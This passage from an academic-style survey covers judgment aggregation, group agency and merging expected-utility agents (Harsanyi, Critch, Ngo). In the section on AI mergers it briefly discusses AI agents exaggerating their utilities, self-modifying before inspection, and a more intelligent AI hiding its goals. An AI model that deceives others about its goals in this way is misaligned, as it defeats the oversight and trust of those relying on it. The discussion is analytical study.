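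In their later work they prefer to give up systematicity and treat some claims differently from others. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote only on p and q, and the court deduces the rest from the results. Both claims pass by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. Under the same procedure, the employees would give up their pay rise although none of them wants to, so a premise-based procedure can violate a requirement very like the Pareto condition.

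The premise-based procedure also requires agreement about which claims are the premises. These must be logically independent, but several sets of claims may qualify, and a person who is confident about a conclusion may treat it as evidence against one of the premises. If the premises don't settle every other claim, the group's judgments will be incomplete.

Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote only on liability, and the majority finds the defendant not liable. The court then has a verdict but no stated reasons for it, since it could hold that there was no contract, that there was no breach, or neither. If it must publish an opinion, it needs another rule to choose among these.

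The judges can keep their group decisions consistent by taking the claims in a fixed order and voting on each unless their earlier decisions already settle it. If they start with p and then take q, they find the defendant liable, as in the premise-based procedure. If they start with "p and q" and then take p, they reject liability, accept that the contract was valid and must conclude that there was no breach, which only judge 2 believes. If they take q second instead, they must conclude that there was no valid contract, which only judge 3 believes. All three results are consistent, and whoever sets the order chooses among them.

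Pettit favours a straw vote. The members vote on everything, look at the results, discuss which judgment to change if the results conflict, and then vote again. The judges might decide that the evidence for a breach was the weakest part of the case and reverse themselves on q. They may not agree on what to reverse. But only this procedure lets the group's provisional view influence what its members do next, so it comes closest to describing the group and its members acting on each other.

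The group can also adopt the consistent set of judgments that requires the fewest changes to its members' votes. In the court, this leads to a tie, because adopting any one judge's answers means changing two answers for each of the other two judges, or four in total. Rejecting every claim means changing five.

Voting on premises at least gives the court judgments of the right type, so it can sit as a member of a larger court. But the verdict can still depend on how the judges are grouped. Suppose nine judges form three panels. The first two panels vote like our court, and in the third, all the judges reject both p and q. Two panels find the defendant liable, so a court composed of the three panels does too. If all nine judges vote on the premises together, p and q get only four votes each, and the defendant is found not liable. The panels could avoid this by reporting their tallies for each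 premise and leaving the conclusion until the end, as the districts could in the vote on moving office.

### The case for group agents

List and Pettit used these results in their book *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They rely on Dennett's intentional stance. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both.

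For the intentional stance to work on a group, the group's attitudes must fit together, mostly fit the facts, and lead to action. The discursive dilemma threatens the first condition. A court that accepted every majority view would endorse p, endorse q and deny "p and q", and nobody could predict what it would do next. A court that reliably repairs such conflicts must sometimes overrule most of its members on a claim, so its judgment on each claim can't be a function of their judgments on that claim alone.

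Two courts with identical judges can reach different verdicts if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions. List and Pettit infer that the members' attitudes alone can't explain what such a group does. They argue that the group has beliefs and goals of its own, in the same functional sense as a person, but they don't claim that it contains anything besides its members and the way they are organised.

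The theorem rules out deriving the court's view of liability from the judges' views of liability. But anyone who has the rules and the judges' votes on p and q can still work out the verdict without mentioning what the court believes. The case for a group agent therefore also depends on the claim that describing the court as an agent is shorter or more reliable than describing its judges. This is plausible for a lawyer preparing the next case, to whom what the court has held matters more than who voted for which premise, but less plausible for a colleague who knows the judges well.

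### Objections and replies

In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2023), Lars Moen argues that this picture leaves out the agency of the members, who act strategically and so control what the group believes. He accepts that majorities can be inconsistent but denies that this is a reason to treat the group as an agent.

His argument applies to the court as follows. Suppose judges 2 and 3 care only about the verdict and want the defendant to go free. Under the premise-based procedure, judge 2 can falsely deny p, the claim that there was a valid contract. The court then rejects p and the defendant goes free, just as under the conclusion-based procedure. Suppose instead that the judges care about the court's findings on p and q. Under the conclusion-based procedure, judges 2 and 3 then have a reason to vote for liability, even though they don't believe the defendant is liable, so that the court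 can accept both premises. The defendant is then liable under either procedure. In both cases the outcome depends on what the judges care about and not on the court's procedure, which undermines the argument that the procedure gives the court a mind of its own.

Strategic voting can even give a group beliefs that none of its members hold. Suppose all three employees know that the danger is serious, but two oppose the pay sacrifice for other reasons. If those two don't know how their colleagues will vote, they may vote against every premise to make the sacrifice less likely to pass, and the company will then officially conclude that there is no serious danger.

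List and Pettit know about strategic voting and look for ways to make honesty attractive to members. They can't rely on the voting procedure alone, given results like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A better reply is that Moen's argument applies only to judges who care much more about some claims than others and are willing to misstate their views. A judge who has to defend each vote in a written opinion may be unwilling to do so. Even when everybody votes strategically, the group can reach consistent judgments, so it may lose its independence from its members and still behave like an agent. The same reasoning would also count against people if a person's mind consists of competing agents, which Moen's argument has to deny.

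An older objection concerns consciousness. Fourie describes Manuel Velasquez's view that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. According to Velasquez, people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, while a corporation has them only "as if", by analogy or because a legal system treats it as having them. H. D. Lewis had argued soon after the Second World War that only individuals act and answer for their actions. List replies that social scientists describe firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents and couldn't otherwise make sense of their behaviour. The two sides partly mean different things by "agent". If agency requires consciousness, a voting procedure won't create it, but none of the formal theories of aggregation includes that requirement. Velasquez's point matters more for blame, and Fourie accordingly treats the legal agency of corporations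 as conventional but their moral agency as contested.

Townsend doubts that group agents can be both indispensable and unmysterious. Pettit rejects the idea that some higher force animates a group, and holds that group agents are "made, not born". Townsend asks who makes them. If the members design the procedure and also carry out the repairs, they arguably deserve the credit for the group's rationality. This argument seems most convincing for the straw vote, where members make the repairs by persuading and bargaining with each other. It is weaker for a company whose rules predate all its current staff, though the staff still have to keep following those rules.

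Rovane (2014) accepts that groups can be agents but objects that List and Pettit still treat human beings as natural persons who are already unified. On her view, rational unity is always a product of effort and will. People can achieve it across a whole human life, within part of one, or across a group. When a group achieves it, its members typically can't each achieve it across their whole lives as well.

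By this standard, our court isn't a genuine group agent, because judge 2 can accept that the court has found the defendant liable and still believe that the defendant isn't liable. Rovane contrasts genuine group agency with political arrangements of this sort, in which everyone remains a separate agent. List and Pettit can reply that it is an advantage if a member can disagree with the group and remain a member. But if Rovane is right about the more unified groups, making the group an agent changes its members, and a theory that starts with a fixed list of members and adds a group would leave out that change.

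### Which group did it?

Even if groups can act, it's often unclear which group to hold responsible for a particular act. If two members of a gang rob a bank while a third keeps watch, did all three rob it? What about a fourth who was asleep at home? Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, objects that earlier logics of action go to one of two extremes. In some, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group containing it, which would include the sleeper. In others, no larger group does, which would exclude the lookout.

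His alternative explains a group's act by the help that its parts give each other. Write E₁φ for "agent 1 brings about φ" and A₂φ for "agent 2 tries to bring about φ". Agent 1 successfully assists agent 2 if

E₁(A₂φ → φ) ∧ A₂φ.

In words, agent 1 makes sure that φ happens if agent 2 tries to bring it about, and agent 2 does try. The same definition applies when groups replace the two agents. A *cohesion network* for a group lists which of its subgroups must assist which others. The group brings about φ if all the assistance in at least one permitted network takes place. For example, three people lifting a piano might form a network in which each assists the other two. A network must involve every member and no outsiders, and the whole group can't be one of its parts. The lookout counts if their help fits into a permitted network, but the sleeper doesn't count because they neither tried nor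 helped. Whoever applies the logic has to choose which networks to permit, so the logic alone doesn't settle disputed cases of responsibility.

Groups and individuals appear in the same places in these formulas, but the groups are not agents in List and Pettit's sense. Every statement about what a group does translates into statements about what individuals do and try to do. A group tries to achieve something only if each of its members tries, so the employees can't try as a company to buy the safety guard when none of them wants to, even though a premise-based procedure gives them that goal. Troquard concedes that this account of group attempts is arguably too simple and says another reductive definition could replace it.

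*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning roughly a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A collective could be that capable without being an agent itself. A thousand AI systems that decided every claim by majority vote might judge each one very well and still accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". To count as a single agent on List and Pettit's account, the collective would also need a reliable way to repair such conflicts and act on the result.

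## Two expected-utility maximisers who merge

Suppose Alice and Bob are expected-utility maximisers who want a single new agent to make their decisions. They might be two companies planning a merger, or a couple sharing a household robot, as in an example from Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Unlike rankings and yes-or-no judgments, their utility functions show how strong their preferences are, which makes it much easier to form a group that is the same kind of agent as its members. If Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities, a standard method merges them into another expected-utility maximiser. The main doubts are whether they would want that agent, and whether anything similar works when they disagree on the probabilities.

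### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard method comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he made three assumptions about choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities.

1. Every member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
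3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) lists four axioms. Completeness and transitivity make the preferences an ordering, and continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no probability can balance them. The fourth axiom, *independence*, is the most controversial. If one lottery is better than another, it must remain better when we mix both with the same chance of some third lottery. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice.

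The second assumption requires the group to be the same kind of agent as its members, as Arrow's collective rationality did. Buchanan would presumably have objected to it on the same grounds, but here it describes what Alice and Bob are trying to build. The third assumption is related to the Pareto condition. On its own it allows negative weights, so the group could prefer whatever Alice dislikes. Harsanyi suggested a stronger version in a footnote, under which the group must share any member's preference if nobody has the opposite one. This makes every weight positive.

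Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof for two people, which we can illustrate with numbers. Alice and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each gives a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. Alice gives an apple 0.6, so she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. Bob gives a strawberry 0.8. On the group's scale, two bananas have utility 1 and two coconuts have utility 0. What is the group's utility if Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

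In one coin toss, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Alice a one in two chance of an apple and Bob a one in two chance of a strawberry. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be indifferent too. Since two coconuts count as 0, the group's utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal its utility for "apple and coconut" plus its utility for "coconut and strawberry".

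Now suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Alice is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and Bob is unaffected, so the group is indifferent too. If the group gives utility w to Alice having a banana while Bob has a coconut, it must give 0.6w to Alice having an apple while Bob has a coconut. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth 0.8v, where v is the utility of Bob having the only banana. The group's utility for the apple and the strawberry together is therefore 0.6w + 0.8v. Since the group gives a utility of 1 to both having bananas, w and v add up to 1. If they are equal, the total is 0.7.

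The general theorem rests on the same idea. The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, so its expected utility can depend only on theirs. Mixing two lotteries averages the group's expected utility and each member's in the same proportions, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

A weighted sum isn't subject to Arrow's theorem because it violates his condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom despite the similar name. Whether the group ranks tea above coffee depends on how strongly each member prefers one to the other, and we can measure that strength only from choices that involve other options.

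The theorem leaves the weights open. Doubling all of Alice's utilities and halving her weight leaves every group decision unchanged. The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI acting for many people, therefore picks one utility function to represent each person before adding them up. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, and *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2018) describes his argument in detail. It imagines an impartial observer who ranks policies as if he or she had an equal chance of having each member's preferences. But the observer must then compare one person's utilities with another's, and whether anyone can do that is controversial.

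Harsanyi thought he had put utilitarianism on a firm foundation. The standard objection is that utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure how well off people are. This is a serious problem for a moral theory, but a much less serious one for Alice and Bob, who can bargain over the weights.

### Merging in stages

The merged agent has one utility function and the probabilities that Alice and Bob already shared, so it can merge with a third agent, Carol, in the same way. Harsanyi's method therefore has closure. Adding utility functions is also associative if we keep track of the weights. As with the flatmates' temperatures, the pair has to count twice when it merges with Carol so that all three have equal weight.

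The result is less obvious if the weights come from the agents' preferences. Mongin and Pivato mention one such rule, *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales all the utility functions to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Suppose the three are choosing a holiday.

| | Beach | Mountains | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Carol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

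If all three merge at once, they go to the beach. If Alice and Bob merge first, their totals are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the pair slightly prefers the lake. Rescaling these totals to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0 and 1, which turns the slight preference into the strongest one the rule allows. Even if the pair counts twice because it has two members, the lake now beats the beach by 2 to 1.

Relative utilitarianism therefore has closure but not associativity. To get both, the agents must agree on weights for the original members and keep them at every later merger. Nobody can infer these weights from the merged agent's choices, because those choices don't fix the scale of its utility function. In effect, merging has both properties when each agent is paired with a number for its weight.

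Harsanyi's theorem also applies to only one fixed set of preferences at a time, so it doesn't give an aggregation rule in the strict sense. If Alice changes her mind about apples, the weights may change too. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem for rules that must handle many sets of utility functions, which makes it easier to compare with other results in social choice theory.

### Who gets the cake?

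In a 2025 post about scale-free theories of agency, Richard Ngo argued that this sort of merger is too inflexible. He imagined Alice and Bob, who each have utility linear in the amount of cake they get, so a second slice is worth as much as the first.

Let x be Alice's share of a single cake and let w be her weight, with 1 − w for Bob. The merged agent's utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

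This is greatest when Alice gets the whole cake if w is more than a half, and when Bob gets it all if w is less than a half. If w is exactly a half, x cancels out and the agent doesn't care how the cake is divided. It may share the cake evenly, but the smallest incentive would lead it to give everything to one of them. Ngo pointed out that Bob would reject the first agent, Alice would reject the second, and the third is very fragile.

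The example depends on linear utilities. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are instead the square roots of their shares, the merged agent with equal weights strictly prefers an even split, which gives a total of about 1.41, to giving one person the whole cake, which gives a total of 1. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets four-fifths of the cake. Square roots are probably the better model of ordinary bargaining, because people usually care less about each further slice, as most investors do about each further pound.

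Agents with linear utilities can still gain from merging. One reader of Ngo's post said that Alice should be happy with a merged agent that doesn't care who gets the cake, because it will give each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If this is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, and the savings buy more cake, each of them expects slightly more than half of what they could have made together. Someone with linear utility should give up a guaranteed amount of cake for a one in two chance of slightly more than twice as much.

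### Fairness and the independence axiom

Suppose the cake can't be cut, the weights are equal, and Alice and Bob would like to toss a coin for it. The merged agent gives utility ½ to Alice having the cake, ½ to Bob having it, and so ½ to the coin toss. It has no reason to prefer the toss to handing the cake to Alice.

The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Many people think society should prefer the toss, because it gives Bob a fair chance. But independence rules out this preference, because a group that is indifferent between the two winners must also be indifferent between either of them and a lottery over both. Diamond concluded that we shouldn't impose independence on the group, even if we impose it on individuals.

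Under Harsanyi's assumptions, a group can't value fairness unless at least one member does. Suppose we treat "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the cake by decree" as different outcomes. If Alice and Bob care about fairness themselves, the difference appears in their own utility functions, and the group can value the first outcome more highly without violating any axiom. If they care only about cake, they are both indifferent between the two outcomes, and Harsanyi's third assumption makes the group indifferent too.

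Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber change the assumptions in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, allowing society's judgment of an outcome to depend on the chances people had beforehand and on what would have happened otherwise. A simpler rule that favours a coin toss is to maximise the product of the two expected utilities. Giving Alice the cake for certain yields 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin yields ½ × ½ = ¼. But a group that follows this rule isn't an expected-utility maximiser, so closure is lost.

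If the coin favours Alice, a group that likes fair tosses may want to toss again, since handing over the cake now would just give it to Alice for certain. Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom partly because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier agreements, or even hypothetical ones. A group that did this would remember that Bob had already had his chance, and would give Alice the cake. This seems reasonable, but it makes the group's choice between two outcomes depend on history, so a utility function over who gets the cake no longer describes the group.

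### Would rational agents merge this way?

Another reader of Ngo's post thought he had underrated the standard answer. Suppose two AIs are considering a merger and compare the expected utilities that various merged agents would give them. If another merger would be better for both, they should choose it, so they should end up on the *Pareto frontier*, where neither can gain without the other losing. According to this reader, the mergers that reach the frontier are exactly those that produce an expected-utility maximiser.

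Critch proves a version of this claim. Each plan is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Since they can toss coins to choose between plans, they can reach every point on the line between any two plans. The region they can reach is therefore convex, and at any point on the frontier we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a weight for each person's expected utility, and no plan has a higher weighted sum than the one at that point.

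With square-root utilities, the frontier for the cake is a quarter of a circle, and each pair of weights picks out a single division. With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line, and the merged agent is indifferent between all its points. For flat stretches, the reader suggested tossing a coin before merging to decide whether to build an agent that works for Alice or one that works for Bob. The reader expected most real agents to have preferences complicated enough to make the frontier curved, so they wouldn't need the coin.

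Ngo replied that the argument ignores trust. He compared the merger to a marriage. If each spouse makes some decisions alone, and they can't always talk first, their choices will sometimes conflict, so they will fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who promises to take the other's interests into account. But once in power, the dictator has little reason to keep that promise, and the other spouse knows this in advance. So each keeps some power, and they accept the waste. He thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

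He also thinks honesty is a problem, because a merged agent that adds up utilities has to learn them from Alice and Bob, who can both gain by exaggerating. The agent that gives each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply creates a reason to misstate costs. It also encourages outsiders to interfere, for example by offering the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. Whoever loses a coin toss, or discovers that they will never again be the cheaper one to feed, has a motive to back out.

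A third reader suggested a way to enforce the deal. Each AI could agree to be replaced by a new one that both sides watch being built and whose source code both can inspect. The old AI then shuts down and hands over its resources. Ngo accepted that this might work if the code contains an explicit utility function, but not if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Even an explicit utility function may not be enough, because Alice could say that she gets very angry without cake and then modify herself to make this true before the inspection.

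The third reader answered that the AIs could base the merger on evidence of what each originally wanted, such as training records, and that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another's real goals. Ngo doubted this because a more intelligent agent is also better at hiding its goals. Someone else suggested that AIs would benefit from developing a way to reveal their internal workings to each other. They compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union tolerating some of each other's spies, who could have reported that a suspected attack was a false alarm.

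Ngo's favourite example of an alternative is I-cut-you-choose, in which Alice cuts the cake, Bob picks a piece, and neither has to trust the other. The procedure is incentive-compatible and gives each of them half if both value every part of the cake equally. But Ngo concedes that such a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, only those of the people who follow it. He hopes to recover beliefs and goals for the group through what he calls coalitional agency, in which markets would supply the beliefs and voting would supply the goals.

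The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Critch's geometry describes the best agreements available to members who know each other's utilities and can bind themselves to a plan. Ngo is asking what members can achieve when they can do neither. Critch lists honesty as an open problem, since Alice may gain by overstating how well she would do without a deal. Ngo conceded that simple, explicit goals make mergers easier, whether or not the agents strictly maximise expected utility. Companies do merge, and shareholder value comes close to being such a goal. When a royal marriage unified Spain, the interests of two monarchs represented the much more complicated interests of their countries. Closure is easier in these cases because someone has already simplified what the members want.

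### When Alice and Bob disagree about the weather

So far Alice and Bob have agreed on every probability. Suppose now that Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90 per cent and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent. Their utilities are again linear in cake. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it rains and Bob gets it if it stays dry. Each then expects 0.9 of a cake, much more than the half they would each get from an even split.

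An agent with one probability distribution and fixed weights will never choose this deal as its uniquely best option. Let p be its probability of rain and w its weight for Alice. Always giving her the cake has a utility of w, and always giving it to Bob has a utility of 1 − w. The deal has a utility of

pw + (1 − p)(1 − w),

which is an average of the other two. An average can't be greater than the larger of the numbers that go into it, so the agent always likes one of the simpler plans at least as much. If w is a half, it is indifferent between all three.

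Economists call the two situations *risk* and *uncertainty*, as Mongin and Pivato explain. Under risk, as in roulette, everyone uses the same probabilities, while under uncertainty, as in betting on horses, people have to supply their own. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that someone whose choices satisfy suitable axioms acts as if they had a probability distribution and a utility function. Different people can have different distributions. Harsanyi's theorem holds under risk but does not extend to uncertainty.

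In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved that if members differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and the Pareto condition must copy one of its members. Under stronger versions of the Pareto condition, no group of such members can satisfy both requirements.

Two side bets show why. Someone offers Bob a bet that doesn't affect Alice. He wins one slice if it stays dry and loses eight if it rains. He expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 of a slice, so he wants to accept. A merged agent that gives Bob's utility any weight will agree only if its own probability of rain is less than one in nine. Someone then offers Alice the reverse bet, in which she wins one slice if it rains and loses eight if it stays dry. She also wants to accept, but the merged agent will agree only if its probability of rain is more than eight in nine.

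No single probability satisfies both requirements. Giving the unaffected person a crumb of cake, so that both people strictly prefer the bet, makes no difference because the crumb can be as small as we like. The group can avoid this problem only by giving one person no weight, in which case it adopts the other's beliefs and wishes.

Mongin and Pivato describe the group's options using two versions of the Pareto principle. The *ex ante* version requires the group to respect unanimous preferences held before anyone knows what will happen. The *ex post* version requires it to respect unanimous preferences about final outcomes and to weigh the uncertainty by its own standards. A group that wants to avoid a dictator can adopt the first, adopt the second, or look for a compromise.

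Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 2004. In their example, two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Their agreement rests on beliefs that can't both be right, and it isn't clear that society should honour it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore applied the Pareto condition only to choices whose outcomes depend only on events to which all the members give the same probability. They proved that the group's probabilities are then a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.

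With equal weights, the merged agent thinks rain is as likely as not and sees no advantage in the deal about the cake. Merging is again closed, and it is also associative if everyone keeps track of the weights for both beliefs and utilities. But merging in stages can hide a disagreement. If Carol also thinks rain is as likely as not, she and the merged agent agree perfectly, although Alice and Bob still disagree as much as before.

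This seems more suitable for a government than for two agents deciding whether to merge. A government may have good reason to forbid a duel that both people have agreed to. But if the new agent refuses Alice and Bob's deal, both are worse off in their own judgement, and they could make the bet with each other before they merge.

### Shifting weight towards the better forecaster

Critch keeps the ex ante Pareto principle and gives up fixed weights instead. He considers two players who are building a machine that will make a series of observations and take an action after each. The players may have different utility functions and different beliefs about how the world works, and each knows what the other believes. They choose a *policy*, which specifies what the machine should do after every possible history.

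His main theorem describes every policy on the Pareto frontier. After the machine has made observations o, it must choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the players agreed on at the start. P₁(o) is the probability player 1 assigned in advance to seeing o, given what the machine has done so far. E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility player 1 expects after updating their own beliefs on o. The second half of the formula contains the same quantities for player 2. One works out the policy backwards from the last action, because the value of an early action depends on what the machine will do later.

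The machine therefore evaluates each player's interests using that player's own beliefs. It also multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what the machine observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and she gets the cake. If both repeat their forecasts each day and treat the days as independent, a second rainy day makes her weight 81 times his, while a dry second day makes their weights equal again.

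In Critch's own example, which also involves a cake, a robot will see the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice gives red a probability of 90 per cent, and Bob gives green the same probability. Each of them assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half a cake and 0 to no cake, so a second half is worth less than the first. If Alice gets the cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, they each expect a utility of 27. Splitting the cake equally would give each of them only 20.

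A robot with fixed weights can't give both players at least 27. If Alice's share of the total weight is less than one-third, it gives Bob the whole cake. If her share is between one-third and two-thirds, it splits the cake, and above two-thirds it gives her everything. Breaking ties differently at the boundaries doesn't change this result. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would always predict equally well, their relative weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

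Critch shows that the machine is still an expected-utility maximiser, in an indirect sense. A policy is on the Pareto frontier exactly when it is optimal for a single agent who believes that someone tossed a hidden coin, weighted by w₁ and w₂, before anything else happened. This agent thinks the coin decided whether Alice or Bob is right, both about how the world works and about which utility function to maximise. When it rains, the agent becomes more confident that the coin landed Alice's way, so it gives more weight to her utility.

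This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the merged agent's utility depends on the hidden coin as well as on who gets the cake, and his framework doesn't allow that. But it does restore closure. The merged agent has the same formal description as its members, with a larger set of possible states of the world, so it can be a player in another merger. Critch notes that his results extend to any number of players combined one after another in any order. Associativity follows as it does for Harsanyi, because a weighted coin toss followed by another is equivalent to a single toss with more outcomes.

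The agent's beliefs are then harder to take at face value, because no such coin exists. Critch calls the variable a fiction and observes that it links claims about how the world is to claims about what one ought to want, which philosophers often regard as a mistake. From outside, the machine seems to change its values when the weather changes. Critch suggests that a person put together like this might experience the change as discovering the answer to a moral question. It might be simpler to describe the machine as two people settling a bet, and on Dennett's test this would count against treating it as one agent.

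The theorem doesn't identify a deal that both players would accept, because the policy "do whatever Alice wants" is also on the Pareto frontier. It is also a strong assumption that each player knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Bob is confident because he has seen a weather forecast that Alice hasn't, she should ask him about it before she bets her share of the machine. And after a few wet days Bob will have almost no influence, so Ngo's worry about members who back out fully applies.

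### Patience

Alice and Bob can have the same beliefs and tastes but differ in how much they care about the future. Economists usually represent this with a *discount factor*. If Alice's is 0.5, she values a benefit tomorrow half as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit the day after tomorrow a quarter as much. Suppose Bob's is 0.9, they will share all benefits equally, and the merged agent gives their utilities equal weight.

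| Delay | Alice | Bob | Average | Factor by which the average falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 days | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 days | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

Alice's and Bob's valuations each shrink by a constant factor every day, but the factor for their average changes. The average is multiplied by 0.70 on the first day, 0.76 on the second and 0.81 on the third. The factor keeps rising towards Bob's 0.9 because Alice hardly cares about the distant future, so Bob's preferences dominate there. Averaging agents who each have a constant discount factor therefore need not produce another agent with a constant discount factor.

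This makes the pair inconsistent over time. For example, they might be offered a choice between 10 slices each tomorrow and 14 slices each the day after. Today, the earlier option is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7 to the merged agent and the later one is worth 0.53 × 14 = 7.42, so it plans to wait. Tomorrow, the 10 slices will be worth 10 and the 14 slices a day later only 0.70 × 14 = 9.8, so it will take the 10 instead. Neither member would switch alone, because Alice prefers the 10 slices on both days and Bob prefers the 14.

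Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if members discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their utilities that respects the Pareto condition and has no dictator is inconsistent over time. In a laboratory experiment published in 2014, they had participants act as planners for groups whose members differed in patience. About three-quarters of the planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

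The inconsistency arises because the pair returns to equal weights each morning. If the merged agent sticks to the plan that looked best on the first day, the weights must change over time. By the second day, Alice's weight has fallen by half and Bob's by only a tenth, so their ratio is 5 to 9. With those weights, waiting for the 14 slices is still the better choice. Critch's machine would behave like this, since it follows a single policy chosen at the start and its players' utility functions can assign any values to different days. After a week, Bob's weight would be about sixty times Alice's. Alice accepted this when she cared mainly about the first few days, but by then she would have strong reason to ask for a new deal.

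## A committee in which every member has a veto

Alice and Bob had to agree on weights before they could merge. A group can do without weights if every member has a veto, meaning the group acts only when all members agree and otherwise keeps what it has. This rule has both closure and associativity, without anyone having to track headcounts. But the group will often be unable to compare two options.

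### Preferences with gaps

Someone's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. We can tell this apart from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit. But someone torn between a flat by the sea and a flat near their parents will probably still be torn if one landlord takes a pound off the rent.

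A committee whose members all have vetoes can have incomplete preferences even if each member has a complete ranking. Suppose no member's ranking contains ties, and the committee replaces the status quo only when every member prefers the new option. Member 1 ranks the options X, Y, Z and member 2 ranks them Z, X, Y. Both prefer X to Y, so the committee does too. But member 1 puts Z last and member 2 puts it first, so the committee can't compare Z with either of the others. It will therefore switch from Y to X if it can, but will keep Z if that is the status quo.

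We can't treat these gaps as ties. Z would then need the same utility as both X and Y, which would make X and Y equal, but the committee prefers X to Y. So no utility function represents its preferences.

Member 3 now joins and ranks the options Y, X, Z. Members 1 and 2 agreed only that X is better than Y, and member 3 disagrees. The three members don't agree on any comparison, so the committee will keep whichever option it already has.

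### Committees of committees

The committee's preferences form a *partial order*, a ranking that is transitive and has no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. A complete ranking is a partial order that ranks every pair, so we can let members have partial orders too.

The result is then always another partial order. If the committee prefers a to b and b to c, so does every member. Each member's preferences are transitive, so they all prefer a to c, and the committee does too. The committee's preferences also can't contain a cycle, because the same cycle would have to appear in every member's preferences, which have none.

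The veto rule is also associative, meaning that the result doesn't depend on how members are grouped. A committee of committees prefers a to b when each of its committees does, which happens when everybody on each of those committees does. For example, members 1 and 3 agree that X and Y are both better than Z, while members 2 and 3 agree on nothing. Whichever two of the three combine first, the committee ranks no option above another once the third member joins.

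Adding a second member with the same ranking changes nothing. With at least two members, the rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering.

### From the gaps back to the members

Conversely, every partial order is the agreement of some set of complete rankings. This is the Dushnik–Miller theorem, which *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) applies to preferences. For a finite set of options, we can prove it by taking every complete ranking that fits the partial order. These rankings all agree on the pairs that the partial order ranks. They agree on nothing else because, as *Planarity and dimension I* (2025) notes, for any unranked pair some of them rank one option higher and some the other. To build a ranking that puts a above b, where a and b are an unranked pair, we add that comparison to the partial order. This can't create a cycle, since b isn't already above a. We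 then list the options from the top down, each time picking one that no remaining option beats.

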